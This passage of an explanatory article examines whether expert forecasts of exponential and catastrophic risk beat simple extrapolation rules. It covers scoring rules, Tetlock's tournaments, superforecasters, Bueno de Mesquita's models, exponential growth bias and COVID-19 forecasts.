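# Can expert forecasts of exponential or catastrophic risk beat simple extrapolation?

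## What would it mean for an expert to beat simple extrapolation?

One standard test in forecasting research checks whether experts predict events more accurately than a rule that needs no knowledge of the subject, such as "next year will be like this year" or "the trend will continue". The psychologist Philip Tetlock began running large tests of this kind on political experts in the 1980s, and researchers have since extended them to epidemics, new technologies, artificial intelligence (AI) and threats to human survival. Governments ask experts about all of these subjects, and an expert's forecast adds something only if it improves on what anyone could get by applying a simple rule to past figures.

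Whether an expert has beaten simple extrapolation depends on whom researchers count as an expert, which extrapolation rule they use for comparison, how they score the forecasts and what kind of question they ask.

### The forecasters

A domain expert is someone with professional or research knowledge of the subject, though studies define expertise differently. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, a study of forecasts about nuclear weapons and national borders, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues counted people as experts if they had postgraduate training in a relevant discipline and saw the topic as central to their professional identity. Participants classified themselves. In 1988 they answered one true-or-false item about their careers, and in 1997 they rated themselves on a five-point scale, with the top two points reserved for people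 who had written on the topic. The researchers would have preferred a test like doctors' board exams but had no way to run one.

A superforecaster is a generalist chosen for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that won a contest run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Each year the project gave the title to the top 2% of its volunteers (Kokotajlo 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). The questions generally looked between a month and a year ahead, and the organisers chose ones to which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. A superforecaster's record therefore mostly covers short horizons (the time between a forecast and the date it is about) and events with a fair chance of going either way, and includes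 little about the 2050s or events with a one-in-a-thousand chance.

The people with neither claim differ between studies. Some are educated generalists. In Tetlock and colleagues' study, the "non-experts" on nuclear proliferation were the other participants in the same exercise, well-informed people who did not specialise in it. Others are members of the public. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of AI systems' forecasting, recruited 500 people through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a site for finding survey participants. An expert who beats one of these groups would not necessarily beat the other.

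The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 gathered 169 domain experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with a sample of the educated public and with two simple rules. In the same institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025, experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly answer questions about AI.

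### The rules

The no-change forecast is that the latest value will persist. The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* also calls it the naive or random-walk forecast, because no forecast does better when a series is a random walk. Each step is then unpredictable, so the last value holds all the useful information. For a yes-or-no question about whether something will change, the no-change forecast gives the change a probability of 0.

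The base-rate forecast assigns every event a probability equal to the frequency of similar events, so it depends on which events are counted as similar. If the question is which countries will acquire nuclear weapons, adding Iceland and Fiji to the list lowers the base rate but provides no information about Iran. A base rate can also rely on hindsight. Tetlock and colleagues gave their base-rate rule the actual frequencies over the following 5, 10 and 25 years, which nobody could have known when the forecasters answered. They acknowledge that this gave the rule an unfair advantage, so beating it is harder than beating a rule available at the time.

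Trend extrapolation carries on the change seen so far. It is linear if it adds a constant amount each period, and exponential if it multiplies by a constant factor. Take a quantity that has gone 1, 2, 4, 8. Here are the next three values under each rule:

| Rule | Next | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Linear, adding the average step so far (2.33) | 10.3 | 12.7 | 15 |
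| Linear, adding the last step (4) | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Exponential, doubling | 16 | 32 | 64 |

All four rules count as simple, and by the third period the highest forecast is eight times the lowest. Suppose an expert expects growth to slow somewhat and forecasts 14, 24 and 40. If the quantity keeps doubling and reaches 64, the expert misses by 24, no-change by 56 and the linear rule with the last step by 44, while doubling is exactly right. If growth stalls instead and the third value is 11, the expert misses by 29, no-change by 3, the same linear rule by 9 and doubling by 53. In both cases the expert beats one kind of extrapolation and loses to another, so a researcher who picked the rule after seeing the data could report either result.

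In most tournaments, forecasters estimate the probability that a quantity will pass some threshold, but a trend line gives only a single number. To get a probability from it, a researcher has to put a band of error around the line, for instance by treating the series as a random walk with drift.

### Scoring probabilities

Most of these studies use the Brier score. Each forecast is scored as (f − x)², where f is the probability given and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. These scores are then averaged over all the resolved questions, meaning those whose outcome is known. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, the worst possible forecaster gets 1, and anyone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

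Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters could sometimes improve their marks by "playing the system", or forecasting something other than what they expected. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he proposed a score that removes this incentive. If an event has a true chance p and the forecaster says f, the expected score, where lower is better, is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The forecaster controls only the last term, which is smallest when f equals p. Statisticians call such a score proper. A forecaster who cannot tell which days are more likely to be rainy therefore does best by giving the base rate every day, which is 30% if it rains on three days in ten.

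(Brier's original formula adds the squared gap for "rain" to the squared gap for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2. The IARPA tournament used that version. Its scores on yes-or-no questions need halving before anyone compares them with the scores here.)

Suppose one of ten possible events happens. A forecaster who gives every event a 0% chance has a squared error of 1 on the event that happens and 0 on each of the other nine, for an average of 0.10. A forecaster who gives every event a 10% chance has squared errors of 0.81 on the event that happens and 0.01 on each of the others, for an average of 0.09. A third forecaster gives a 50% chance to the event that happens and 5% to each of the others. Those squared errors are 0.25 and 0.0025, for an average of about 0.027.

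Knowing the base rate improves the score by only 0.01 here, and most of the available improvement comes from knowing which of the ten events are more likely to happen. Researchers separate these two skills. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about a tenth of the events given a 10% chance should happen. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. (Some papers call it resolution, which is unrelated to a question being resolved.) The Brier score equals the calibration error, plus a term for how uncertain the events were, minus discrimination. The uncertainty term is the base rate times (1 − the base rate), so here it is 0.09 for every forecaster.

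| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 | infinite |
| Always 10% | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 50% for the event that happens, 5% for the rest | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The forecaster who always says 10% is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish the events that will happen from those that won't. The best of the three forecasters has the worst calibration figure, because the one event given a 50% chance happened and none of the nine given 5% did. Ten questions are too few to give a meaningful calibration figure, which requires a long record of forecasts.

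The last column is the log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower is again better, and the score is again proper. Someone who gave 50% to an event that happened scores 0.69, someone who gave 10% scores 2.30, and someone who gave 1% scores 4.61. The score rises without limit as the probability approaches 0, so giving 0% to a single event that happens makes the average infinite, however good the later forecasts are.

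For rare events, the choice between the Brier score and the log score matters a great deal. The Brier score depends on the absolute gap between probabilities, and as *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) notes, it treats errors on either side symmetrically. If the true chance is 1%, a forecast of 0 is expected to do exactly as well as a forecast of 2%. If the true probability is p, forecasting 0 instead of p worsens the expected score by only p², which is one millionth of a point for a one-in-a-thousand event. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, finds this unacceptable. For an event with a one-in-ten chance, always saying 0 gets a better expected Brier score than always saying 25%, even though saying 0 means calling a fairly frequent event impossible. Jewson would replace the Brier score with one based on the likelihood, which amounts to the log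 score.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, also recommend log scoring for questions about human survival, because a forecaster who wrongly gives an event zero probability can recover under the Brier score but never under the log score. Others have objected that the log penalty is too heavy. In practice, participants do forecast 0, sometimes because the scale requires it. Tetlock and colleagues' forecasters used a scale with steps of 0.1 and were told to round anything below 0.05 to 0. The researchers replaced each 0 with 0.01 to keep the log scores finite. In the ten-event example, the same replacement gives the always-0 forecaster a log score of 0.47, while replacing 0 with 0.001 would give 0.69. The no-change forecast's log score therefore depends partly on the replacement value the researcher picks.

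### Averaging

Many studies score an aggregate forecast, the median or average of a group's individual forecasts. The practice goes back at least to Francis Galton, who in 1906 came across 787 guesses at the weight of an ox. The median guess was within nine pounds of the ox's actual weight, as Wang, Hyndman and colleagues recount in *Forecast combinations* (2022).

*Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) sets out the identity behind this. The squared error of the group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses. Say the true value is 64 and two people guess 50 and 70. Their squared errors are 196 and 36, which average 116, and the variance of their guesses is 100. The average guess is 60, so its squared error is 16, which equals 116 minus 100. Since the Brier score is also a squared error, the identity holds for averaged probabilities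 too.

The gain is large here because the two guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth. If the two people guessed 20 and 40 instead, the variance would still be 100, but the average squared error would be 1,256, and the group's guess of 30 would be worse than the better of the two. Averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone shares, such as a common habit of underestimating growth. The identity guarantees only that the group's squared error is no larger than its members' average squared error, not that the group will beat most of its members. Reia and Fontanari found that when professional economists forecast US economic output, the group's average beat most of its members less than 70% of the time. Using the average is still better than picking an economist at random, but the advantage is smaller than the ox example might suggest.

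Averaging forecasts can also give a probability that is too moderate. Tetlock and colleagues distinguish between disagreement caused by noise, which a plain average removes, and disagreement caused by people knowing different things. Suppose an event has a base rate of 10%, and three people each have a different clue that raises their estimate to 30%. Their average is 30%, but someone who had all three clues should say about 86% if the clues were independent. For reasons like this, the Good Judgment Project "extremized" its averages, pushing them towards 0 or 1.

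The combined forecast of fifty experts may beat simple extrapolation even if most of them would lose to it individually. A policymaker who can consult only one or two of them should therefore look at the individual scores.

### The kind of question

National borders and the list of nuclear-armed states stay the same in most years, so a forecast of no change is usually right. Tetlock and colleagues looked for variables with between 5% and 25% change over 25 years, which they hoped would be hard enough to need skill without being hopeless. To beat the no-change forecast on questions like these, an expert mainly has to discriminate, picking out the few cases that will change without raising false alarms about the many that will not.

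For exponentially growing quantities, such as infections early in an epidemic, a no-change forecast is easy to beat, and increasingly so at longer horizons. If the series 1, 2, 4, 8 doubles ten more times, it reaches 8,192. The no-change forecast is still 8, and adding 4 each time gives 48. An expert can be far more accurate than both and still do worse than someone who just kept doubling. The exponential trend is therefore the benchmark that matters. Because this kind of growth eventually slows, an expert can improve on the trend by predicting roughly when that will happen.

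Forecasts of rare events, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, are also hard to judge. Suppose the true risk of some disaster is 1% a year. Over ten years the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%. So about nine times in ten the disaster doesn't happen, and someone who forecast 0 gets a perfect Brier score and a perfect log score, while someone who gave the correct probability scores slightly worse. Researchers need many such questions, or a very long wait, before the scores start to favour the better forecaster.

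People also make arithmetic errors over long horizons. If the risk is 1% a year and the years are independent, the risk over a century is 63.4%. Tetlock and colleagues describe two tempting shortcuts. Adding up the yearly risks gives 100%, and using the yearly figure for the whole century gives 1%. Two forecasters who agree about next year's risk can therefore disagree widely about the risk by 2100.

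The categories overlap. Whether a new virus will kill ten million people is a question about both a rare event and a quantity that doubles every few days if nothing stops it. Human extinction has never happened, so a simple count of past cases gives a base rate of zero, which is the same as the no-change forecast.

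## What did Tetlock's first tournaments find?

Tetlock's first tournaments grew out of a 1984 argument about the Soviet Union's future. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, an interview with Nathan Labenz, he recalls that American liberals feared President Reagan would drive the Soviet leadership back towards Stalinism, while conservatives thought the Soviet system would never change. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms surprised both sides, but afterwards each explained them in a way that fitted its existing beliefs. This led Tetlock to start recording experts' probabilities before events happened. The project ran for almost twenty years, and he published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

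### The forecasters and their questions

Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on politics and economics. They had made 82,361 forecasts by 2003, according to Tschoegl and Armstrong's *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (2007). Gardner and Tetlock's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011) gives a figure of about 28,000. The two numbers probably refer to the same answers, since most questions had three possible outcomes and each outcome needed its own probability.

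A typical question asked whether a country's economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Others asked whether a governing party would lose its position, keep it or strengthen it, or whether defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. Participants rated each outcome from 0 to 10. Each of them forecast about seventeen variables for each of four countries, two inside their specialism and two outside it, according to Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, an assessment by a grantmaking foundation. The same person therefore supplied forecasts both as a domain expert and as a well-informed outsider. (Tetlock called the outsiders "dilettantes".)

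The book's short-term forecasts covered one or two years, and its long-term forecasts usually covered three to five. Only a few ten-year forecasts had come due by 2005, and the 25-year forecasts did not come due until 2022.

### The rules they competed against

The easiest benchmark to beat was random guessing, Tetlock's "dart-throwing chimpanzee", which gives each of the three outcomes a one-third chance. He also used base-rate forecasts and extrapolation rules that predicted each country's recent trend would continue. If a country's defence spending had been rising, for example, such a rule would predict a further rise.

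The most demanding opponents were statistical models called generalised autoregressive distributed lag models. A simple model from this family looks like this:

yₜ = a + b₁yₜ₋₁ + b₂yₜ₋₂ + cxₜ₋₁ + error

Here y might be a country's inflation rate and x its central bank's interest rate. "Autoregressive" means that the model uses earlier values of y to predict the next one. "Distributed lag" means that other variables can affect y over several later periods, which requires more x terms than the one shown here. The researcher chooses the coefficients a, b₁, b₂ and c that best fit past data, then puts in the latest figures to get a forecast.

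The two simplest rules are special cases of this model. With b₁ = 1 and the other coefficients at 0, the model forecasts no change. With b₁ = 2, b₂ = −1 and the rest at 0, it forecasts that the last change will repeat, which is linear extrapolation. The model can therefore match a simple rule where that rule fitted the past best, and depart from it where other information helped. Its forecast can be converted into probabilities using the size of its past errors. If it predicts growth of 2.5% with a standard error of one percentage point and a bell-shaped distribution of errors, the middle band in the growth question above has a probability of about 55%, and each outer band about 23%.

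### How they ranked

Gardner and Tetlock report that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple extrapolation, and that the statistical models beat everyone. Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that this result is rarely mentioned.

Specialists and outsiders scored nearly the same. Open Philanthropy reproduces the book's scores for both groups, and the third and fifth columns below restate them using Tetlock's guide to the scale. A calibration error of 0.01 on that scale is a typical gap of 10 percentage points between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and a discrimination score of 0.01 accounts for about 6% of the variation in outcomes.

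| Forecasts | Calibration error | Typical gap | Discrimination | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, short-term | 0.023 | 15 points | 0.027 | 16% |
| Outsiders, short-term | 0.024 | 15 points | 0.023 | 14% |
| Experts, long-term | 0.026 | 16 points | 0.021 | 13% |
| Outsiders, long-term | 0.020 | 14 points | 0.021 | 13% |

Experts had slightly better discrimination than outsiders on forecasts one or two years ahead. On forecasts three to five years ahead, that advantage disappeared, and the experts' calibration was worse than the outsiders'.

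These figures also allow a rough comparison with a base-rate forecast that used the actual frequencies, which would score 0 on both calibration error and discrimination. Subtracting discrimination from calibration error, as the Brier score does, puts both groups very close to that forecast. The experts were 0.004 better than it in the short term and 0.005 worse in the long term, while the outsiders were 0.001 worse in the short term and 0.001 better in the long term.

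The experts did poorly partly because they overestimated the chance that the status quo would change. LeCompte reports in a review of *Expert Political Judgment* that forecasters generally made this mistake, and that experts made it more than outsiders. Experts were also overconfident. Tetlock told Labenz that when they were 85% sure of something, it happened roughly 65% or 70% of the time.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

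Some experts were consistently better than others. Thinking style explained the difference, but political ideology, qualifications and access to classified information did not. Tetlock measured thinking style with a questionnaire and used the labels "foxes" and "hedgehogs", which he took from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Berlin had borrowed them from the Greek poet Archilochus, who wrote that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing.

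Hedgehogs are experts who apply one large idea to many subjects and often call outcomes certain or impossible. Foxes draw on many sources, qualify what they say and distrust grand theories. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. Hedgehogs as a group did worse than random guessing, while foxes did better. Gardner and Tetlock say that foxes sometimes beat extrapolation, though not by much. Tschoegl and Armstrong say that neither group beat the simple rules, and Kokotajlo reads the book's main chart the same way.

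Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions in their own field. LeCompte suggests this may be because their thinking became less flexible the more they knew. Foxes also learned more from failed forecasts, changing their views by 59% of the amount that Bayes' theorem (the formula for revising a probability on new evidence) prescribed, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

Some hedgehogs objected that the questions were too short-range, because their forecasts described deep trends that would eventually prevail. But Collins points out that the hedgehogs believed in conflicting trends, so at most a few of them could be right.

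The hedgehogs' errors largely canceled out. The average of their forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', and it beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat only about 70% of individual foxes.

Imagining many possible futures made each one seem more likely, especially to foxes. Tetlock asked some participants whether Canada would break up, then asked them to put probabilities on many detailed ways in which it might or might not happen. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the average total was 1.58, and among foxes it was 2.09. When the foxes adjusted their figures to add up to 1, their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

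Tetlock observed these styles but did not assign them, so the results cannot show that a hedgehog who learned to think like a fox would forecast better.

### The chimpanzee misreading

Many people remember the book as proof that experts forecast no better than chance. Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that Michael Gove, a British politician who campaigned to leave the European Union in 2016, used it to dismiss economists' warnings. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock calls this use "a somewhat dangerous misreading".

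Tetlock and colleagues later wrote that experts in the study struggled to beat specialists from other fields, and had trouble beating base-rate extrapolation on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. They added that the study did not show that experts' forecasts were no better than a chimpanzee's. It also did not show that forecasting beyond three or five years is futile, because it had almost no data on such forecasts.

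Tetlock's phrasing had contributed to the misreading. In 2011, he and Gardner described the average expert as only a bit better than the chimpanzee and called the predictive value of doctorates and Nobel Prizes "disconcertingly close to zero". In *Superforecasting* (2015), they wrote that experts' accuracy had declined toward chance five years out. The table above shows a much smaller decline. Discrimination, which is zero for guessing, fell by about a fifth for experts and by less for outsiders.

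Beating the chimpanzee, or random guessing, was also harder than it sounds. Collins summarises the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Tetlock picked difficult questions and offered only sensible answers. A random choice between three plausible ranges for economic growth can never be a prediction of a million per cent, so it already benefits from the expertise of whoever set the ranges. Easier questions would have made the experts look better against chance, but would have helped them less against extrapolation, which would also have done well on those questions.

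### Bueno de Mesquita's objection

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita accepted Tetlock's verdict on experts but thought he had tested the wrong kind of expertise. In *Judging Judgment* (2010), Bueno de Mesquita argues that knowing many facts about China does not give anyone a method for turning them into predictions. His own method uses game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. Country experts list the players in a dispute and estimate each one's position, influence, level of interest in the issue and, in the newest version, willingness to compromise. The model then simulates rounds of bargaining to predict the outcome.

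He cites a study by Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst. The model and the experts who supplied its data both got the direction right about 90% of the time. The model got the outcome exactly right about 60% of the time, twice as often as the experts. Tetlock had replied to such figures that a 90% hit rate is no achievement for someone forecasting dry weather in Phoenix, and that averaging the experts' views might do as well as the model.

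Bueno de Mesquita answered with two tests. In the first, he gave the model 1980 data on about 100 countries and had it predict how democratic each would be in every year from 1981 to 2008, on a scale from 0 to 100. The no-change forecast kept every country at its 1980 score. The table gives the size of the errors in points on that scale.

| Period | Model, mean error | No change, mean error | Model, median error | No change, median error |
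|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1990 | 16 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| 1991–2000 | 20 | 26 | 15 | 10 |
| 2001–2008 | 19 | 29 | 12 | 15 |

The no-change forecast was much more accurate than the model in the first decade. In the 1990s the model had a lower mean error but still had a higher median error, so its advantage came from countries that had changed a great deal. After 2000 the model had lower mean and median errors.

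This is weaker evidence than a tournament gives. Bueno de Mesquita introduced this version of the model in 2009, when he already knew that communism had collapsed and that many countries had become democracies. He used only 1980 data as inputs, but his knowledge of later events could still have shaped the model's design. A forecast of no change is also easy to beat during a worldwide move towards democracy. A rule that raised every country's score by a few points each year might have beaten it too, but he did not test one.

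The second test addresses Tetlock's point about averaging more directly. It compares the model's forecasts of 162 European Union decisions with a simple average of the members' initial positions, weighted by each member's influence and interest in the issue. The two methods nearly tied on mean error, at 22.8 for the model and 22.5 for the average, though the model had a somewhat lower median error, 12.7 against 14.4. Bueno de Mesquita argues that most of these decisions were too cooperative for a model of hard bargaining, and that he lacked the data on willingness to compromise. On the nine decisions with complete data, the model's mean error was 8.9, against 11.8 for the average, but nine cases are too few to settle which method is better.

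Bueno de Mesquita also reported individual successes. In *Fox-Hedging or Knowing* (Cato Unbound, 2011), he describes telling an investment group in May 2010 that Egyptian president Hosni Mubarak's regime faced replacement within a year. Mubarak fell in February 2011. A single success, reported afterwards, is little evidence of how often such forecasts fail. His published forecasts are better evidence, but the economist Robin Hanson objected in *Forecasting Tournaments Should Cast a Wider Net* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that other forecasters could not have known in advance which topics and dates to forecast to compete with him. Bueno de Mesquita has since opened his software to researchers who want to run comparisons.

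He and Tetlock disagreed less than their quarrel suggests, since statistical models had performed best in Tetlock's own study. Such models need long runs of figures, which exist for inflation but not for most political crises. Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock explain in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that data on world politics are hard to quantify and that it is often unclear which past cases are comparable. People therefore still make most of these forecasts.

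### The Good Judgment Project

In his next tournament, Tetlock tested how accurate people could become with help. The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers for the IARPA contest and scored them on hundreds of questions, such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone. Each year's top 2%, called superforecasters, worked in teams the following year.

Kokotajlo reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. If the ranking had been pure luck, only about 2% would have. The 70% figure somewhat overstates individual skill, because superforecasters worked in elite teams once selected, and teams were on average 23% more accurate than people working alone.

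The project's forecasts beat the official control group's, with Brier scores 60% lower in the first year and 78% lower in the second. By the same measure, they beat rival university teams by 30% to 70%. Within the project, superforecaster teams beat prediction markets, where people trade bets on events, by 15% to 30%, and those markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%. None of these opponents was a panel of experts answering questions in their own field.

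Volunteers who had taken an hour's training labelled the principles they used in their explanations. Only one principle, the use of comparison classes, or base rates, was associated with significantly better forecasts. Tetlock advises starting from the base rate and then adjusting for the details of the case.

Most of the forecasts looked one to six months ahead. Open Philanthropy reproduces a chart from the project that shows accuracy up to about 375 days before a question closed. That far ahead, ordinary forecasters were close to chance, while superforecasters were well above it and about as accurate as they were at 125 days. This suggests that superforecasters' skill fades slowly, but the chart covers only about a year, so it doesn't show how much skill would remain after ten.

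### Do superforecasters beat domain experts?

People often claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30%. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, of the research consultancy Arb, looked for the evidence behind this claim and for other studies that compared skilled generalists with experts. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), they are 99% confident that top forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that these forecasters beat simple models. They found surprisingly few studies of whether forecasters beat experts, and most were weak. In some, the experts had goals other than accuracy, and others had too few experts to produce a good aggregate forecast.

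The 30% figure comes from a study by Goldstein and colleagues, who compared the Good Judgment Project with a prediction market for intelligence analysts. The project's winning entry was a formula that combined volunteers' latest forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records and moved the result closer to 0% or 100%. The analysts' market prices were not adjusted in this way. Leech and Yagudin found that a prediction market of volunteers did about as well as the analysts' market, and that a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, puts the volunteers' advantage in a fair comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant.

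The study did not isolate superforecasters either. The first version of Leech and Yagudin's review said it had, but a reader pointed out that the winning formula also used ordinary volunteers' forecasts. Good Judgment Inc, the company that grew out of the project, confirmed that the study had no superforecaster-only pool, and Leech and Yagudin corrected their text. Another reader noted that the analysts may not have been forecasting in their own fields. They chose their own questions, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa could have been forecasting the rouble.

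In the best study in the review, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one study, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment Inc objected that most of the research in the review did not include superforecasters, and he argued for combining them with experts instead of choosing between them.

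Leech and Yagudin also suggest, with 40% confidence, that subject knowledge could significantly improve forecasts in more complex fields such as machine learning. They argue that predicting which abilities a larger AI system will have takes some understanding of how such systems work.

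## Do experts misjudge exponential growth as other people do?

Most questions in Tetlock's early tournaments concerned things that change slowly, such as defence spending or the party in power, whereas infections in an epidemic can double every few days. Most people underestimate quantities that grow this way, a tendency psychologists call exponential growth bias. If experts share this bias, someone who simply extends the curve should be able to beat them.

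COVID-19 was an unusually good test of whether experts misjudge exponential growth, because thousands of people and dozens of modelling teams recorded forecasts as infections rose, peaked and fell. Experts underestimated the pandemic, though by less than the public did. Extending the recent trend worked fairly well for forecasts a week ahead but could fail badly when growth stopped.

### The bias in the laboratory

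In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue an exponential series, y = e^(bx), by intuition. Each value was e^b times the one before. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) report in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* that people's answers fitted a growth factor of αe^(βb), where α was 1 or slightly more and β was typically below 0.2, meaning that people typically used less than a fifth of the true exponent.

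If a series doubles at every step, someone who used exactly a fifth of the exponent, with α at 1, would produce estimates that still grow exponentially, but by about 15% a step instead of 100%. After ten steps, their estimate would be 4 times the starting value, while the true value would be 1,024 times the starting value.

Wagenaar and Timmers found that showing people more of the series did not help. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) found that people made considerably smaller errors with a decreasing series than with an increasing one. Growth can be presented as a decreasing series. For example, a rising number of infections in a town is also a falling number of residents per infection. When the series was shown as numbers rather than a graph, about a quarter of participants gave the statistically correct answer.

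The bias also affects how people handle money. If someone borrows $1,000 and repays $1,200 in twelve equal monthly instalments, the annual interest rate looks like 20% but is about 35%, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, Stango and Zinman (2009) used surveys from the 1970s and 1980s that asked households about a loan of this kind. They argue that the bias explains why people underestimate both the interest rate on a loan and the future value of an investment. More-biased households borrowed more, saved less and gained more from financial advice, even after the researchers controlled for many other household differences.

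People who misjudge exponential growth may not look for such advice. *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2017) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants were overconfident about their answers to questions involving exponential growth and about their ability to answer them with a spreadsheet.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments, run in March 2020, that tested Americans for this bias about COVID-19. In the first, participants guessed the total number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses rose in almost a straight line. On average, they overestimated the totals for the first three days and underestimated those for the last two, so they underestimated growth by 45.7%.

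In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, and that the number of US patients was doubling every three days. This short instruction partly corrected their guesses. In the third experiment, all participants received the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then estimated growth over the next 15 days. At that rate, cases multiply by 32 in 15 days. Participants who worked through the period in three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than those who went straight to the last day. Both corrections also increased support for social distancing.

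The step-by-step method corrects the arithmetic, but it does not tell anyone how long the doubling will last.

### Does training remove the bias?

Mathematical training does not seem to stop people from misjudging exponential growth. Lammers and colleagues cite earlier research that found the bias among mathematically sophisticated people and among those with relevant experience of growth, including a 2009 study by Christandl and Fetchenhauer on how laypeople and experts misperceive economic growth. However, experience may make people easier to correct. Lammers and colleagues also cite a study in which Israelis who had lived through very high inflation in the early 1980s were more receptive to information that helps people overcome the bias.

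These results mostly concern intuitive answers. An epidemiologist can run a model, or at least multiply step by step, so the bias could affect an expert's first guess without affecting a considered forecast.

### UK experts and the public

In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 UK experts and 2,086 members of the UK public to forecast COVID-19's toll by the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). The experts, recruited through social media, included 65 statisticians, 44 mathematical modellers, 35 clinicians, 19 epidemiologists and one virologist, with some people in more than one category.

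Each participant gave a best estimate and a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true figure. The table shows each group's median estimate and, in brackets, the share of its members whose range contained the true figure. The "numerate public" are the laypeople who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

| By the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts | Numerate public | All public |
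|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 (36%) | 25,000 (16%) | 20,000 (10%) |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million (40%) | 800,000 (12%) | 250,000 (8%) |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 (42%) | 30 (10%) | 50 (10%) |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 (57%) | 30 (27%) | 40 (20%) |

(Only the first outcome is a direct count. The researchers derived the others from estimates of the virus's fatality rate.)

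The experts look only slightly better than the public at forecasting deaths. Their median forecast was 40% of the actual number, compared with 27% for all laypeople. But the laypeople greatly underestimated how many people would catch the virus and greatly overestimated what share of them would die, and these two errors partly cancelled out. On infections, where exponential growth matters most directly, the experts' median was 16 times the public's and much closer to the actual number. Some laypeople may have been thinking only of confirmed cases, which would exaggerate the difference.

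The experts' low figures do not prove that they misjudged exponential growth. A number that doubled every week for the 38 weeks left in the year would grow about 275 billion-fold, so no expert could have answered by extending the curve. The experts had to guess when the growth would stop and whether it would start again, and someone who understood exponential growth perfectly could have given a low figure by assuming that restrictions would hold.

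The ranges give clearer evidence of a mistake. A well-calibrated person would expect three of the four ranges to contain the outcome. The experts' ranges contained it an average of 1.8 times, compared with 0.7 for the numerate public and 0.5 for the public as a whole. Asking for a best estimate first may have made everyone's ranges too narrow, since people tend to stay close to a figure they have already given. Recchia and colleagues also note that these were informal answers with little reward for accuracy, so they may not represent the work of scientists who advise governments.

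Other early surveys found similar errors. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a UK survey from March 2020, found that healthcare workers and the public both underestimated the pandemic's scale and duration, though healthcare workers underestimated them by less. Recchia and colleagues describe a German survey from mid-March in which the public forecast the number of deaths by year-end. The death toll passed the median forecast 16 days after the survey.

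### Infectious-disease modellers

McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed a more specialised group: researchers who build or interpret models of infectious disease. They ran 13 weekly surveys between February and May 2020, with 41 participants in total and about 19 in a typical week. They averaged the participants' probabilities with equal weights.

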